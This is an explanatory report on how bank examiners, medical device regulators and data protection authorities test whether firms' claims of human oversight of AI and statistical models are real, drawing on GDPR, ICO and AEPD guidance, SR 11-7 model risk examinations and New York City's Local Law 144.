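# How supervisors verify claimed human oversight of deployed AI

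## What a claim of human oversight says and who checks it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements by which people review, correct, overrule or stop an AI system's outputs or actions. Banks use AI systems to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to help read scans, and public agencies use them to sort benefit claims. These organisations often state that a person remains in charge. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, make similar claims.

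Bank examiners, medical device regulators and data protection authorities have legal powers to investigate whether such a statement is true. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. A firm can truthfully claim one of these elements and leave its listeners to assume the others.

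### Four claims under one phrase

The phrase "human in the loop" covers at least four arrangements, and they demand very different amounts of work from the human.

A firm that claims human oversight may mean that a person decides every case and the AI only gives advice. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, set up such an arrangement in 2017 with its Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted people into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that in practice they frequently followed the tool. To verify such a claim, a supervisor has to find out whether the officers formed their own view, which an organisation chart can't show.

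Human oversight can also mean that a person approves the machine's finished decision before it takes effect. This differs from making the decision, because the approver starts with an answer and only has to let it through. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the income that welfare recipients had declared with tax office data and generated debt notices from the mismatches. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

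A looser arrangement has a person watch the system and step in when something looks wrong. The system acts by itself, and most of its outputs may take effect before anyone has examined them, so oversight depends on the person's attention and reaction time. The EDPS describes a case in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber hit and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators criticised the driver's distraction and also the system's design, because Uber had not adequately ensured that the driver was overseeing the car. Offices that handle large volumes of decisions sometimes replace watching with sampling, in which staff review a subset of the decisions after they have taken effect.

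The least demanding claim is that a person can stop the system, which can be true even if nobody has ever read its outputs. A stop affects every case at once, but somebody has to notice the problem and dare to act. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment form for EU institutions, therefore asks for a formal mechanism that lets operators halt the whole system "without risk of reprisal". The form also distinguishes staff who use a system's recommendations from operators who have authority to suspend the system or disregard its decisions. It includes further items for operators, such as a maximum workload per shift and override buttons that are easy to reach. A supervisor told that there is a human in the loop has to start by asking who that person is and what they can do.

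### Design and operation of a control

Auditors, who faced this problem earlier, call a safeguard a control and check whether its design and operation are sound. The design is sound if the control would do its job when people follow it, and the operation is sound if people do follow it and it works.

GAO's *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness*, guidance from the US Congress's audit office, adds implementation as a step between design and operating effectiveness. A control is implemented when it exists and the organisation has put it to use. Each step depends on the one before it, so a badly designed control cannot operate effectively, however diligently staff carry it out.

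Suppose a bank's policy requires a loan officer to review every refusal that an AI model recommends. To test the design, an examiner asks whether an officer who followed the policy exactly could catch a wrong refusal. An officer who sees only the model's score and not the application could not, and there would be little point in testing the operation. To test the operation, the examiner asks what officers actually did, how consistently they did it over the period, and who did it. Under GAO's standard, a control also fails in operation if the person performing it lacks the competence or authority to do so effectively, as when an untrained reviewer follows a well-written procedure.

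A policy, a job title or a sign-off box proves little about human oversight. The policy records what management wants to happen, the title shows that someone holds a post, and the box shows that the software has a place for approval. A ticked box is very weak evidence that oversight took place, because the tick looks the same whether the reviewer thought for ten minutes or not at all. Such items do not always show even that the oversight was well designed. When the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school grades in 2020, it had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

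Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Client advisers had the authority to override the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. The EDPS reports that some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An inspector who read only the rules would have seen that advisers had the power to decide, but would have missed these obstacles to using it. Talking to the advisers or counting how often they changed a result would have revealed the problem.

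Some ways of looking are better than others. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard that auditors of US listed companies follow when they test controls over financial reporting, ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily yield. From least to most they are:

- inquiry, or asking the people involved;
- observation, or watching them work;
- inspection of the relevant documents;
- re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again and compares results.

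Under the standard, an auditor can never conclude from inquiry alone that a control is effective. An auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it is working. An occasional deviation does not by itself make a control ineffective.

The standard covers company accounts, so its ranking of evidence applies to human review of AI only by analogy. Re-performance is hard to carry over, because two bookkeepers who reconcile the same account should get the same total, whereas two careful loan officers may disagree about the same applicant. Even so, the ranking shows how weak the usual evidence is. If a firm describes its review process in answer to a supervisor's question, that counts as inquiry, and if it hands over its policy, the supervisor has a document about how the process was designed.

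Human oversight is also vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, which ordinary controls share only in part. Even diligent people acting in good faith can do this, because they trust a system that seems expert, feel unqualified to contradict it, and stop looking for contrary evidence once they have an answer. Time pressure makes this worse. Experience did not reliably protect the 27 radiologists who were given incorrect AI suggestions in a 2023 experiment. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983: an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. A reviewer can therefore open every case, spend time on it, sign honestly and still add nothing. The EDPS argues that the decision is then in effect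 automated. Agreement with the machine does not prove automation bias, though, because someone who carefully checks a system that is usually right will usually agree with it.

### Three kinds of supervisor

Bank examiners have the deepest access of the three. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and its *Bank Supervision Process* (2018) sets out its examiners' powers. Federal law entitles them to prompt and unrestricted access to a bank's officers, directors, employees and records of any type. A bank that obstructs them risks enforcement action, and individuals risk prosecution. The OCC also objects to messaging software that permanently deletes internal communications. Every bank gets a full on-site examination at least every 12 or 18 months, and teams of examiners work full time at the largest banks. Examiners can also examine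 work a contractor does for a bank, with the same access to the relevant records, which matters when a bank has bought its AI from someone else. An examiner can therefore watch a review process over months and talk to the people who carry it out.

The public sees little of the result because examination reports are confidential. The OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026) describes rules under which a bank may disclose them only with the OCC's prior approval, apart from specified exceptions. In August 2026, the agency proposed to widen those exceptions and release some older material.

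Examiners have also lost some freedom to act on what they find. Their main formal finding is the "matter requiring attention", a deficiency that the bank has to correct. In August 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued a rule that narrows its use. The rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains that examiners may now issue one only if the bank has violated a banking or banking-related law, or if an imprudent practice has caused, or could reasonably be expected to cause, material financial harm to the bank or the deposit insurance fund. The agencies want examiners to put such risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. A loan review that exists only on paper, but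 breaks no such law and threatens no serious loss, would now ordinarily lead to a "supervisory observation", which the bank can choose whether to act on. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

Medical device regulators have their greatest leverage before a product reaches the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear or approve most moderate- and high-risk devices, including software that analyses medical images, before a company can sell them. At that point the device has no record of routine use, so the FDA judges the design and any studies the maker has run. Evidence of how the device works in practice comes later, from inspections and from the reports that makers must file on deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions.

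The FDA changed its inspection method on 2 February 2026. *Understanding FDA's Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* (Mullen and Baumhardt, 2026) describes a single risk-based approach for pre-approval, routine and for-cause inspections of manufacturers. Inspectors may now also read internal audits and management reviews, which routine inspections used to exclude (*From QSIT to CP 7382.850*, by the consultancy PQE Group). A company is most likely to have recorded its own doubts in these documents. But the inspectors visit the manufacturer, not the workplace of the clinician who is meant to check the software's output.

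Data protection authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, in each member state. They generally do not license systems in advance, and they keep no staff inside firms. They investigate after a complaint or on their own initiative. The GDPR lets them order a firm to hand over information, enter its premises, audit it, order it to change or stop its practices, and fine it. Fines for violating individuals' rights can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Complaints are a weak trigger for investigations because someone must first suspect that a machine made the decision, and the EDPS notes that people are not always aware of this.

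| | US bank examiners | US medical device regulator (FDA) | EU data protection authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What they can demand** | Any bank record; free access to staff; relevant records of contractors | Evidence about the device before sale; later, quality records, internal audits and incident reports | Information needed for an investigation; entry to premises; an audit |
| **When they arrive** | At least every 12 or 18 months; full time at the largest banks | Before sale for most devices of moderate or high risk; then routinely or for cause | After a complaint or on their own initiative |
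| **What they publish** | Formal enforcement actions; examination reports stay confidential | Clearances and approvals, incident reports, warning letters | Many decisions, with practice differing by country |
| **What sanctions they hold** | Required corrections, enforcement orders, money penalties for banks and individuals | Refusal of clearance, warning letters, seizure, court injunctions, money penalties | Reprimands, orders, bans on processing, fines |

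### Why a firm might overstate its oversight

A claim of human oversight can determine whether a law applies. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, equates "solely" with the absence of meaningful human intervention. A lender that can point to a real human decision is outside the restriction, so lenders have a reason to describe a quick sign-off as a real decision.

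Makers of medical software also have an incentive to claim human oversight. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from device regulation if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. When software does need clearance, a tool that assists a doctor is generally easier to defend than one that works alone, because the doctor is there to catch its mistakes. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, depended on doctors to do this. It sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect treatments, and according to the EDPS, many of the doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it.

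Customers also find it reassuring that a person is checking. A firm can say so with almost no effort, while real review takes staff time and gives up some of the speed for which the firm bought the system. A named reviewer also gives the firm someone to blame after a failure.

All of this can happen without anyone lying. Managers who wrote a sound procedure may believe that their staff follow it. Staff who know otherwise have little reason to speak up if their own managers did not want overrides, as in some of the Polish employment offices.

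## Deciding what the claim has to prove

The claim that "a human is in the loop" is hard to disprove, because almost any contact between an employee and an AI system makes it true. Supervisors need narrower claims that could be false, such as that a particular loan officer read the application and could still have changed the refusal before the bank sent it. Most of these claims come from data protection law, because data protection authorities have had to work out how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated.

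### The European rule against token involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, with some exceptions. Under a literal reading of "solely", a firm could avoid this restriction by having an employee click "approve" on every case.

The Article 29 Working Party, a European advisory body on data protection, said in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018) that a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In the guidelines' example of an arrangement that passes, the system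 produces a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before deciding.

Of these requirements, influence is the hardest to show on paper. A firm can document authority with a job description and competence with a training file, but influence depends on whether a person's review could have changed the result in the actual cases.

Under the guidelines, firms should also record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in their data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires before certain kinds of processing. An investigator can ask for this document and compare its description of the reviewer's role, which the firm wrote before anyone complained, with what the staff do.

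### When a score is already the decision

Sometimes one company runs the AI system and another employs the person who oversees it. For example, lenders use scores from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, to judge whether an applicant will repay. An agency in this position can argue that it only supplies a number and that the lender decides.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected that division in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), summarises the ruling. Producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the agency passes the score to another company and that company relies decisively on it when making its decision about the person.

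A supervisor has to find the point at which the outcome becomes fixed, which may be earlier than the firm's flow chart shows and in another company's software. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whom a credit agency's software scores below 500, and a clerk sends out the letters. The clerk is a human in the loop, but the software has made the decision. At a second lender, officers make the decision, because they consider the score alongside the applicant's income, rent and explanation of an old debt, and they approve a fair number of low scorers.

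Most lenders probably fall somewhere between the two, and the ruling doesn't specify a percentage. A supervisor can compare applicants who have similar scores but different circumstances. If nearly all of them get the same answer whatever else is in their files, the score probably determines the outcome. This isn't conclusive, because the score may already reflect the circumstances that a careful officer would have considered.

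The reasoning could also reach companies that sell hiring scores or fraud flags, if their customers rely on the output as heavily.

### The UK definition

The UK has written the test into legislation. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection authority, quotes the new wording, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) applies the same definition to law enforcement, in provisions that came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Anyone who applies the law enforcement version must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers may also make regulations that declare human involvement in certain kinds of case to be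 meaningful or not, so a police force's claim could become true or false without any change in what its officers do.

The ICO's draft, dated 31 March 2026, says what the person should do or have:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this has an actual impact on the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
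- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive. The reviewer should meet these criteria in every decision about someone. The ICO explicitly rejects ad hoc spot checks, because unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. The review must come before the firm applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change it. Entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement, and neither does designing the system, since designers finish their work long before the system decides about anyone in particular.

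These conditions exclude watching a system, sampling its decisions afterwards and being able to switch it off, because all three leave most decisions without a reviewer. A firm that relies on these looser methods can truthfully say it has human oversight, but under the ICO's criteria it is still making solely automated decisions.

Review after a complaint fails for the same reason. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system sets credit card limits from customers' spending and repayment history, and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO classifies this as lacking meaningful human involvement. In its example of an arrangement that passes, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. An investigator who found this arrangement in a real firm would still want to know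 what the review consisted of, because the manager might check whether the trains were running that week or might simply forward every flag as a warning.

The "every case" requirement also makes data protection stricter than the audit of company accounts, where an occasional deviation does not by itself make a control ineffective. Article 22 protects individuals, so a bank whose staff properly review 98% of refusals cannot use that rate to answer complaints from the other 2% of refused applicants, who received solely automated decisions.

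The UK now allows solely automated decisions with significant effects, subject to some restrictions, mainly on the use of sensitive data, so a UK firm whose claim of human oversight fails has not necessarily broken the law. But it must provide safeguards for the people concerned. In the law enforcement version of the rules, these include telling people about the decision and enabling them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A firm that wrongly believes its staff are making the decisions has probably set up none of these safeguards.

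The ICO's criteria are a draft. The consultation on them closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026). The ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which was expected later in the year according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026). Firms seem to need the guidance, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

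### The reviewer's working conditions

A firm can give its reviewers authority and training but still prevent them from using either. The AEPD pays more attention to this than the ICO does. It starts with competence in the legal sense, meaning that the reviewer's job allows them to change the outcome. In its example, a prisoner applies for parole and the file includes an algorithm's prediction of reoffending. A prison officer handling the case can change neither the prediction nor the judge's decision, so the officer's involvement is not evidence of human oversight. The AEPD also expects expertise in the right field, so a health professional who is meant to dispute an automated diagnosis should come from the relevant specialty.

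The AEPD then looks for pressure on the reviewer. An organisation that has spent heavily on a system may discourage staff from questioning it, limit the number of decisions they can dispute, or make trouble for those who do. Reviewers may also defer to the machine without pressure. For these reasons, the AEPD wants continuous checks on how diligently reviewers work, and in some cases more than one reviewer.

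The last group of factors covers practical means: a procedure and software that let the reviewer step in before the decision takes effect, the necessary information, suitable tools and enough time. The reviewer needs more information than the data the system used, and should be able to find out what the system left out and add facts that matter in the case.

To illustrate the time factor, the AEPD gives the example of someone who has to oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day. That person would have to read 10,000 pages a day, or about 21 a minute over eight hours. An investigator can do the same calculation for a real office using the number of cases, their usual length and the staff rota. The result can show that a full review was impossible, but having enough time doesn't prove that staff carried one out.

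The Dutch data protection authority covers similar ground in guidance published on 23 July 2025 after a public consultation. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes the guidance as a set of examples and questions about people, technology and design, process, and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those that the algorithm did not use. The guidance also calls for interfaces that counter automation bias, a manageable workload and genuine authority to override. The authority expects firms to monitor the process with measures such as the override rate, which is the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers override. Supervisors can therefore also ask for this rate, and a firm that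 has never measured it has a weak basis for claiming that its reviewers have influence.

An earlier opinion from the same authority, published by the upper house of the Dutch parliament (Eerste Kamer (2024)), covers government systems that select people for closer inspection. Agencies may make such selections without a specific law if they have first examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination, and if an official then decides, with meaningful involvement, whether the person should face any consequences. If the computer alone decides that, the agency needs a specific legal basis. The official must know how the automated process works and understand how it shapes the final decision. This requirement is demanding because the selection itself can influence the official, who may view a file marked as high risk with more suspicion than one picked at random.

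The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for these conditions between the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Article 26 requires the organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This division helps an investigator work out who is at fault. The provider is responsible if an override button doesn't work, and the organisation is responsible if its staff aren't allowed to press it. The Act applies in stages, and its duties for high-risk systems are among the later ones.

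### Questions that could show the claim is false

The authorities' lists overlap heavily. The table reduces them to nine elements, each with a question for the supervisor and an example of evidence that would count against the firm.

| Element | Question | Evidence that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Point of decision** | Is the outcome still open when the case reaches the person? | Everyone below a cut-off score gets a refusal, whatever else the file contains |
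| **Timing** | Does the review come before the decision takes effect? | Letters, payments or account freezes that carry an earlier time than the review |
| **Coverage** | Does a person review every decision of this kind? | Decisions with no reviewer; review only of samples or complaints |
| **Influence** | Can the review change the result, and does it ever do so? | Reviewers let through outputs that the file plainly contradicts |
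| **Authority** | Can this person alter the decision? | The software offers no way to change the result, or only someone else can approve a change |
| **Competence** | Does the person understand what the system does and where it goes wrong? | Reviewers cannot explain an output or name a known weakness |
| **Information** | Does the person see the relevant facts, including those the system did not use? | The reviewer's screen shows only a score or recommendation |
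| **Time** | Do the workload and the deadline leave room for a real review? | More cases per shift than anyone could read |
| **Independence** | Can the person disagree without suffering for it? | Caps on overrides, speed targets, reprimands for staff who disagree |

As in auditing, supervisors can disprove the claim more easily than they can prove it. One clear failure on authority or timing disproves it for the decisions concerned, but good answers to all nine questions only make it credible. Most of the evidence comes from inside the firm, which is another reason complaints are a weak trigger for investigations.

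Supervisors still have to use judgement, particularly about influence and competence, and they have little case law to guide them. The Dutch authority's consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, quotes a comment that precedents from the EU's Court of Justice and national courts are scarce.

### How New York employers used the claim

A New York City hiring law shows what can happen when firms answer such questions themselves and nobody checks. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) regulates automated employment decision tools, such as software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, comparing how it treats people of different sexes and races. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines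 run up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses the output to overrule conclusions that come from people or other factors.

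An employer is therefore covered if it gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each, but not if it weights all three equally, although applicants would hardly notice the difference. A human decision at the end of the process doesn't exempt the employer, since the department's example of a covered tool only screens CVs at an early stage. The exemption depends on how much weight people give the output, which usually only the employer knows.

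Critics had predicted this. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on 46 public comments on the draft rules and interviews with 17 experts and practitioners who worked with the law. Civil society groups frequently asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist", because employers would use them to claim that the law didn't apply to them. Industry commenters wanted to keep the phrase, and it stayed. As far as the researchers knew, no product on the market fully replaced human decisions in hiring, so in practice the law's reach depended on that phrase. One interviewee said that the definition "creates huge loopholes". Two employers could buy the same model from the same vendor and reach different conclusions about whether the law applied to them.

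The companion study *Null Compliance* (2024) searched employers' websites for the law's effects. In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 trained students searched the sites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers advertising jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. Only 11 of the 391 employers had published both.

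The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some companies had posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which does not by itself exempt them from the law. One had published a bias audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

These numbers do not show that 373 employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may not have heard of the law, may have sent its notices by email, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its recruiters' discretion exempts it. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, because it was drawn largely from employers that hire Cornell University students.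 The exemption does not explain every missing audit. Several audit providers told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to publish it. An employer that publishes poor results gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines.

A regulator with access to the employers' records could have told these cases apart, but the department mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls about such tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's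 *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of how employers behaved.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the publication of results. DLA Piper adds that the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

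Even this comparison covers only 32 companies that had published bias audits, so it leaves out most employers that claimed the exemption, which would have published nothing. The 17 potential violations show that the department checked disclosures poorly, but not how many employers were wrong to say that their recruiters, and not the software, made the choice. British employers have made a similar claim. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the ICO found that tools these employers described as decision support often operated without meaningful human involvement.

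The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, review bias audits more thoroughly and use interviews, demonstrations of the tools and system documentation in its investigations. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all of the potential violations the auditors had identified. Its statement that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance is hard to accept given these refusals, because it will have little evidence of violations if it does not look for them.

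*Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempted it. The department has become more assertive since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division, who has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas. To test an employer's exemption, the department would need more than the demonstrations it has promised. It would have to compare the tool's rankings with the people the recruiters actually advanced, and ask the recruiters to explain any differences.

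## How bank examiners check oversight of models

Bank examiners can make the kind of comparison that New York's department would need, because they can ask a bank for both its model's recommendations and its staff's decisions without waiting for a complaint. But unlike data protection authorities, they start from the concern that a bank may lose money or break the law by relying on a bad model. They therefore mainly check whether competent people have examined the model and can force the bank to change it. Checking whether a loan officer really considered a particular applicant is a smaller part of their work.

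### The 2011 guidance

From 2011 to April 2026, US examiners worked from *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve wrote with the OCC. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. It covers any quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as credit scores, fraud scores or forecasts of loan losses.

Model risk is the risk of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. The model may contain errors, or people may misapply a sound model, for example if a bank builds a model on data about salaried borrowers and then uses it to judge the self-employed.

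The guidance relies on "effective challenge" to control this risk. The Federal Reserve defines it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes, and says that it depends on incentives, competence and influence. An analyst has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on the model's launch, lacks competence if they can't follow the mathematics, and lacks influence if nobody has to answer their reports. Data protection authorities look for much the same qualities in the person who reviews each case, whereas effective challenge usually comes from a small team that studies the model as a whole and may never see a customer's file.

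Much of that team's work is validation, which has three parts. The validators first assess whether the model's design makes sense for its purpose. They then monitor it in use to see whether the bank applies it as intended and whether markets or customers have changed. Finally, they compare its outputs with what happened, such as how many borrowers defaulted. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to review every model at least once a year. Validators were generally to be people who had not built or used the model and had no stake in the result. Developers could do some of the validation work if an independent person reviewed it critically.

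The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook booklet for examiners, quotes guidance that treats overrides as part of model monitoring. According to the guidance, users of virtually any model will sometimes ignore, alter or reverse its output based on their own expert judgement. Banks should evaluate the reasons for these overrides and track their results. If the override rate is high, or if overrides consistently improve on the model, the model often needs revision.

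The passage treats an override as evidence about the model. It contains no matching warning about staff who never override the model, though they would worry a data protection authority more. High and low override rates are both hard to interpret. Still, a bank that followed the guidance would have a log of who disagreed with the model, why, and whether they were right. An examiner can ask for that log to test a claim of human oversight.

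### How an examination proceeds

The OCC's booklet turned the guidance into examination steps. The agency withdrew the booklet in April 2026, but it is probably still the fullest public account of how examiners check the oversight of models. The FDIC's *Model Risk Management* (October 2025), an 11-page examination module, covers similar topics in 36 procedures, and its questions are often blunter. Neither agency expected its examiners to complete every step at every bank, and the FDIC notes that its module may not apply to community banks in general.

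Under the OCC's procedures, examiners begin by reading the work papers from earlier examinations, the reports of internal and external auditors with management's responses, and the list of unresolved problems. They also obtain the bank's policies and the minutes of its board and committees, and ask managers what has changed since the last visit, including staff, data, vendors and the models themselves. For difficult models, they can call in the agency's Risk Analysis Division.

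Examiners then judge how much risk the models create, partly by asking how far the models contribute to decisions. If a bank says that a model only advises its loan officers, and the examiner accepts this, the model will look less risky and may get less attention. Examiners should therefore test a claim of human oversight before using it to narrow the scope of the examination.

The bank's policies should state, among other things, who may restrict a model's use, how the bank approves adjustments to the model's results, and what happens when the model's accuracy falls below a set limit. The FDIC tells examiners to read these policies and then review a sample to see whether the bank's practice matches them.

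The OCC wanted examiners to look in board minutes for signs that directors knew the relevant facts, deliberated on significant issues and challenged what they heard. Minutes are useful because the bank writes them at the time and for its own purposes. But bankers know examiners will read them, so a recorded discussion is weaker evidence than a recorded decision to delay or restrict a model.

Examiners next check whether the bank knows what models it has. Banks keep an inventory that lists each model's purpose, owner, restrictions and validation dates. If examiners find models in use that are missing from the inventory, the FDIC asks them to assess management's reasons. An omission is serious because validators are unlikely to examine a model they don't know about.

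The OCC's version of the inventory records both what the bank designed a model to do and its actual or expected use. These may differ if, for instance, the inventory describes a credit model as support for loan officers, but the lending software sends out refusals without waiting for an officer. An examiner can find such cases, and models missing from the inventory, by tracing a few real decisions back to the systems that contributed to them.

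Examiners talk to bank staff throughout a review. The OCC's steps include discussions with managers and developers and a check on how the bank collects feedback from model users. For AI models, examiners were to find out whether staff understood how the models reach their results. The OCC expected a thorough understanding when a model supports significant decisions, such as whether to grant credit. An examiner might show a loan officer a real credit refusal and ask what drove the score, what the officer would do if the score seemed wrong, and when that last happened. If the officer describes a case, the examiner can look it up.

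Examiners also sample model documents and validation reports. They check whether someone unfamiliar with a model could learn from its documents how it works, what its assumptions are and where it fails. The OCC had examiners determine whether the bank analysed the reasons for overrides and their later results, and whether its assessment of the override rate was reasonable. The FDIC asks whether staff have replaced model results with expert judgement, whether they disclosed this to the model's users, and whether they had reasonable support for it. Its example is an override made because the model had failed or produced results lower than historical experience.

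The FDIC's example seems to concern a forecast for a whole loan portfolio, where a few senior people change one important number. A bank could document such overrides well and still have no record of how its officers treat individual applicants. The OCC's fair lending procedures get closer to individual decisions. Reviewers may manually review loan files to see whether facts outside a statistical model explain the differences it shows between groups.

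### Testing the validators

Validators are the main human check on a bank's models, so examiners need to know whether they are competent and whether the bank heeds them. The FDIC suggests reading the validators' CVs and the contracts of outside firms. It also asks whether validators have an incentive to withhold findings, whether developers or business managers improperly influence the results, and whether the bank's culture puts undue pressure on validators to pass models. A fundamental safeguard is to bar developers and the business line from setting or changing the scope of a validation, because they could otherwise steer the validator away from a weakness they already know about.

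Under the 2011 guidance, as the OCC quotes it, supervisors judge validators' independence "by actions and outcomes", so an organisation chart that shows them in a separate department isn't enough. An examiner can ask for a list of cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use of a model, because of the validators' work. Such cases are evidence of their influence. If the validators have passed every model for five years, the bank's models may be excellent, or the validators may have no influence.

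To tell these apart, the examiner has to look at some of the models directly. The FDIC asks whether examiners identified any critical findings that the validators did not. This comes close to re-performance, the strongest of the auditors' four tests. Suppose an examiner reads a credit model's documentation and notices that its developers used data only on people the bank had lent to, although the bank now uses the model to judge all applicants. If the validation report doesn't mention this, the examiner has reason to doubt the validation team's other reports as well.

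Re-performance works better here than for individual loan decisions, because two experts should usually agree that a group of people is missing from the data.

The FDIC's module also covers what happens after validators find a problem:

- whether anyone lowered the severity of a finding so that the model could pass;
- whether a model with a conditional pass has specific conditions on its use;
- whether any model that failed is still in use, and why;
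- whether validators or another independent party, and not only the developer, confirmed the repair.

When a bank uses a model every day that its own reviewers have failed, an examiner has about the clearest evidence possible that effective challenge does not work at that bank. Competent reviewers reached the right conclusion, and the bank did not act on it.

Banks buy many of their models, and vendors often keep the details secret. The OCC held banks responsible for these models too. It warned them not to take third-party validation reports at face value, and expected them to test how the model performed on their own customers. A bank that couldn't see the code could vary the inputs and see how the outputs changed, or compare the results with those of another model. Examiners also checked whether the contract gave regulators access to information.

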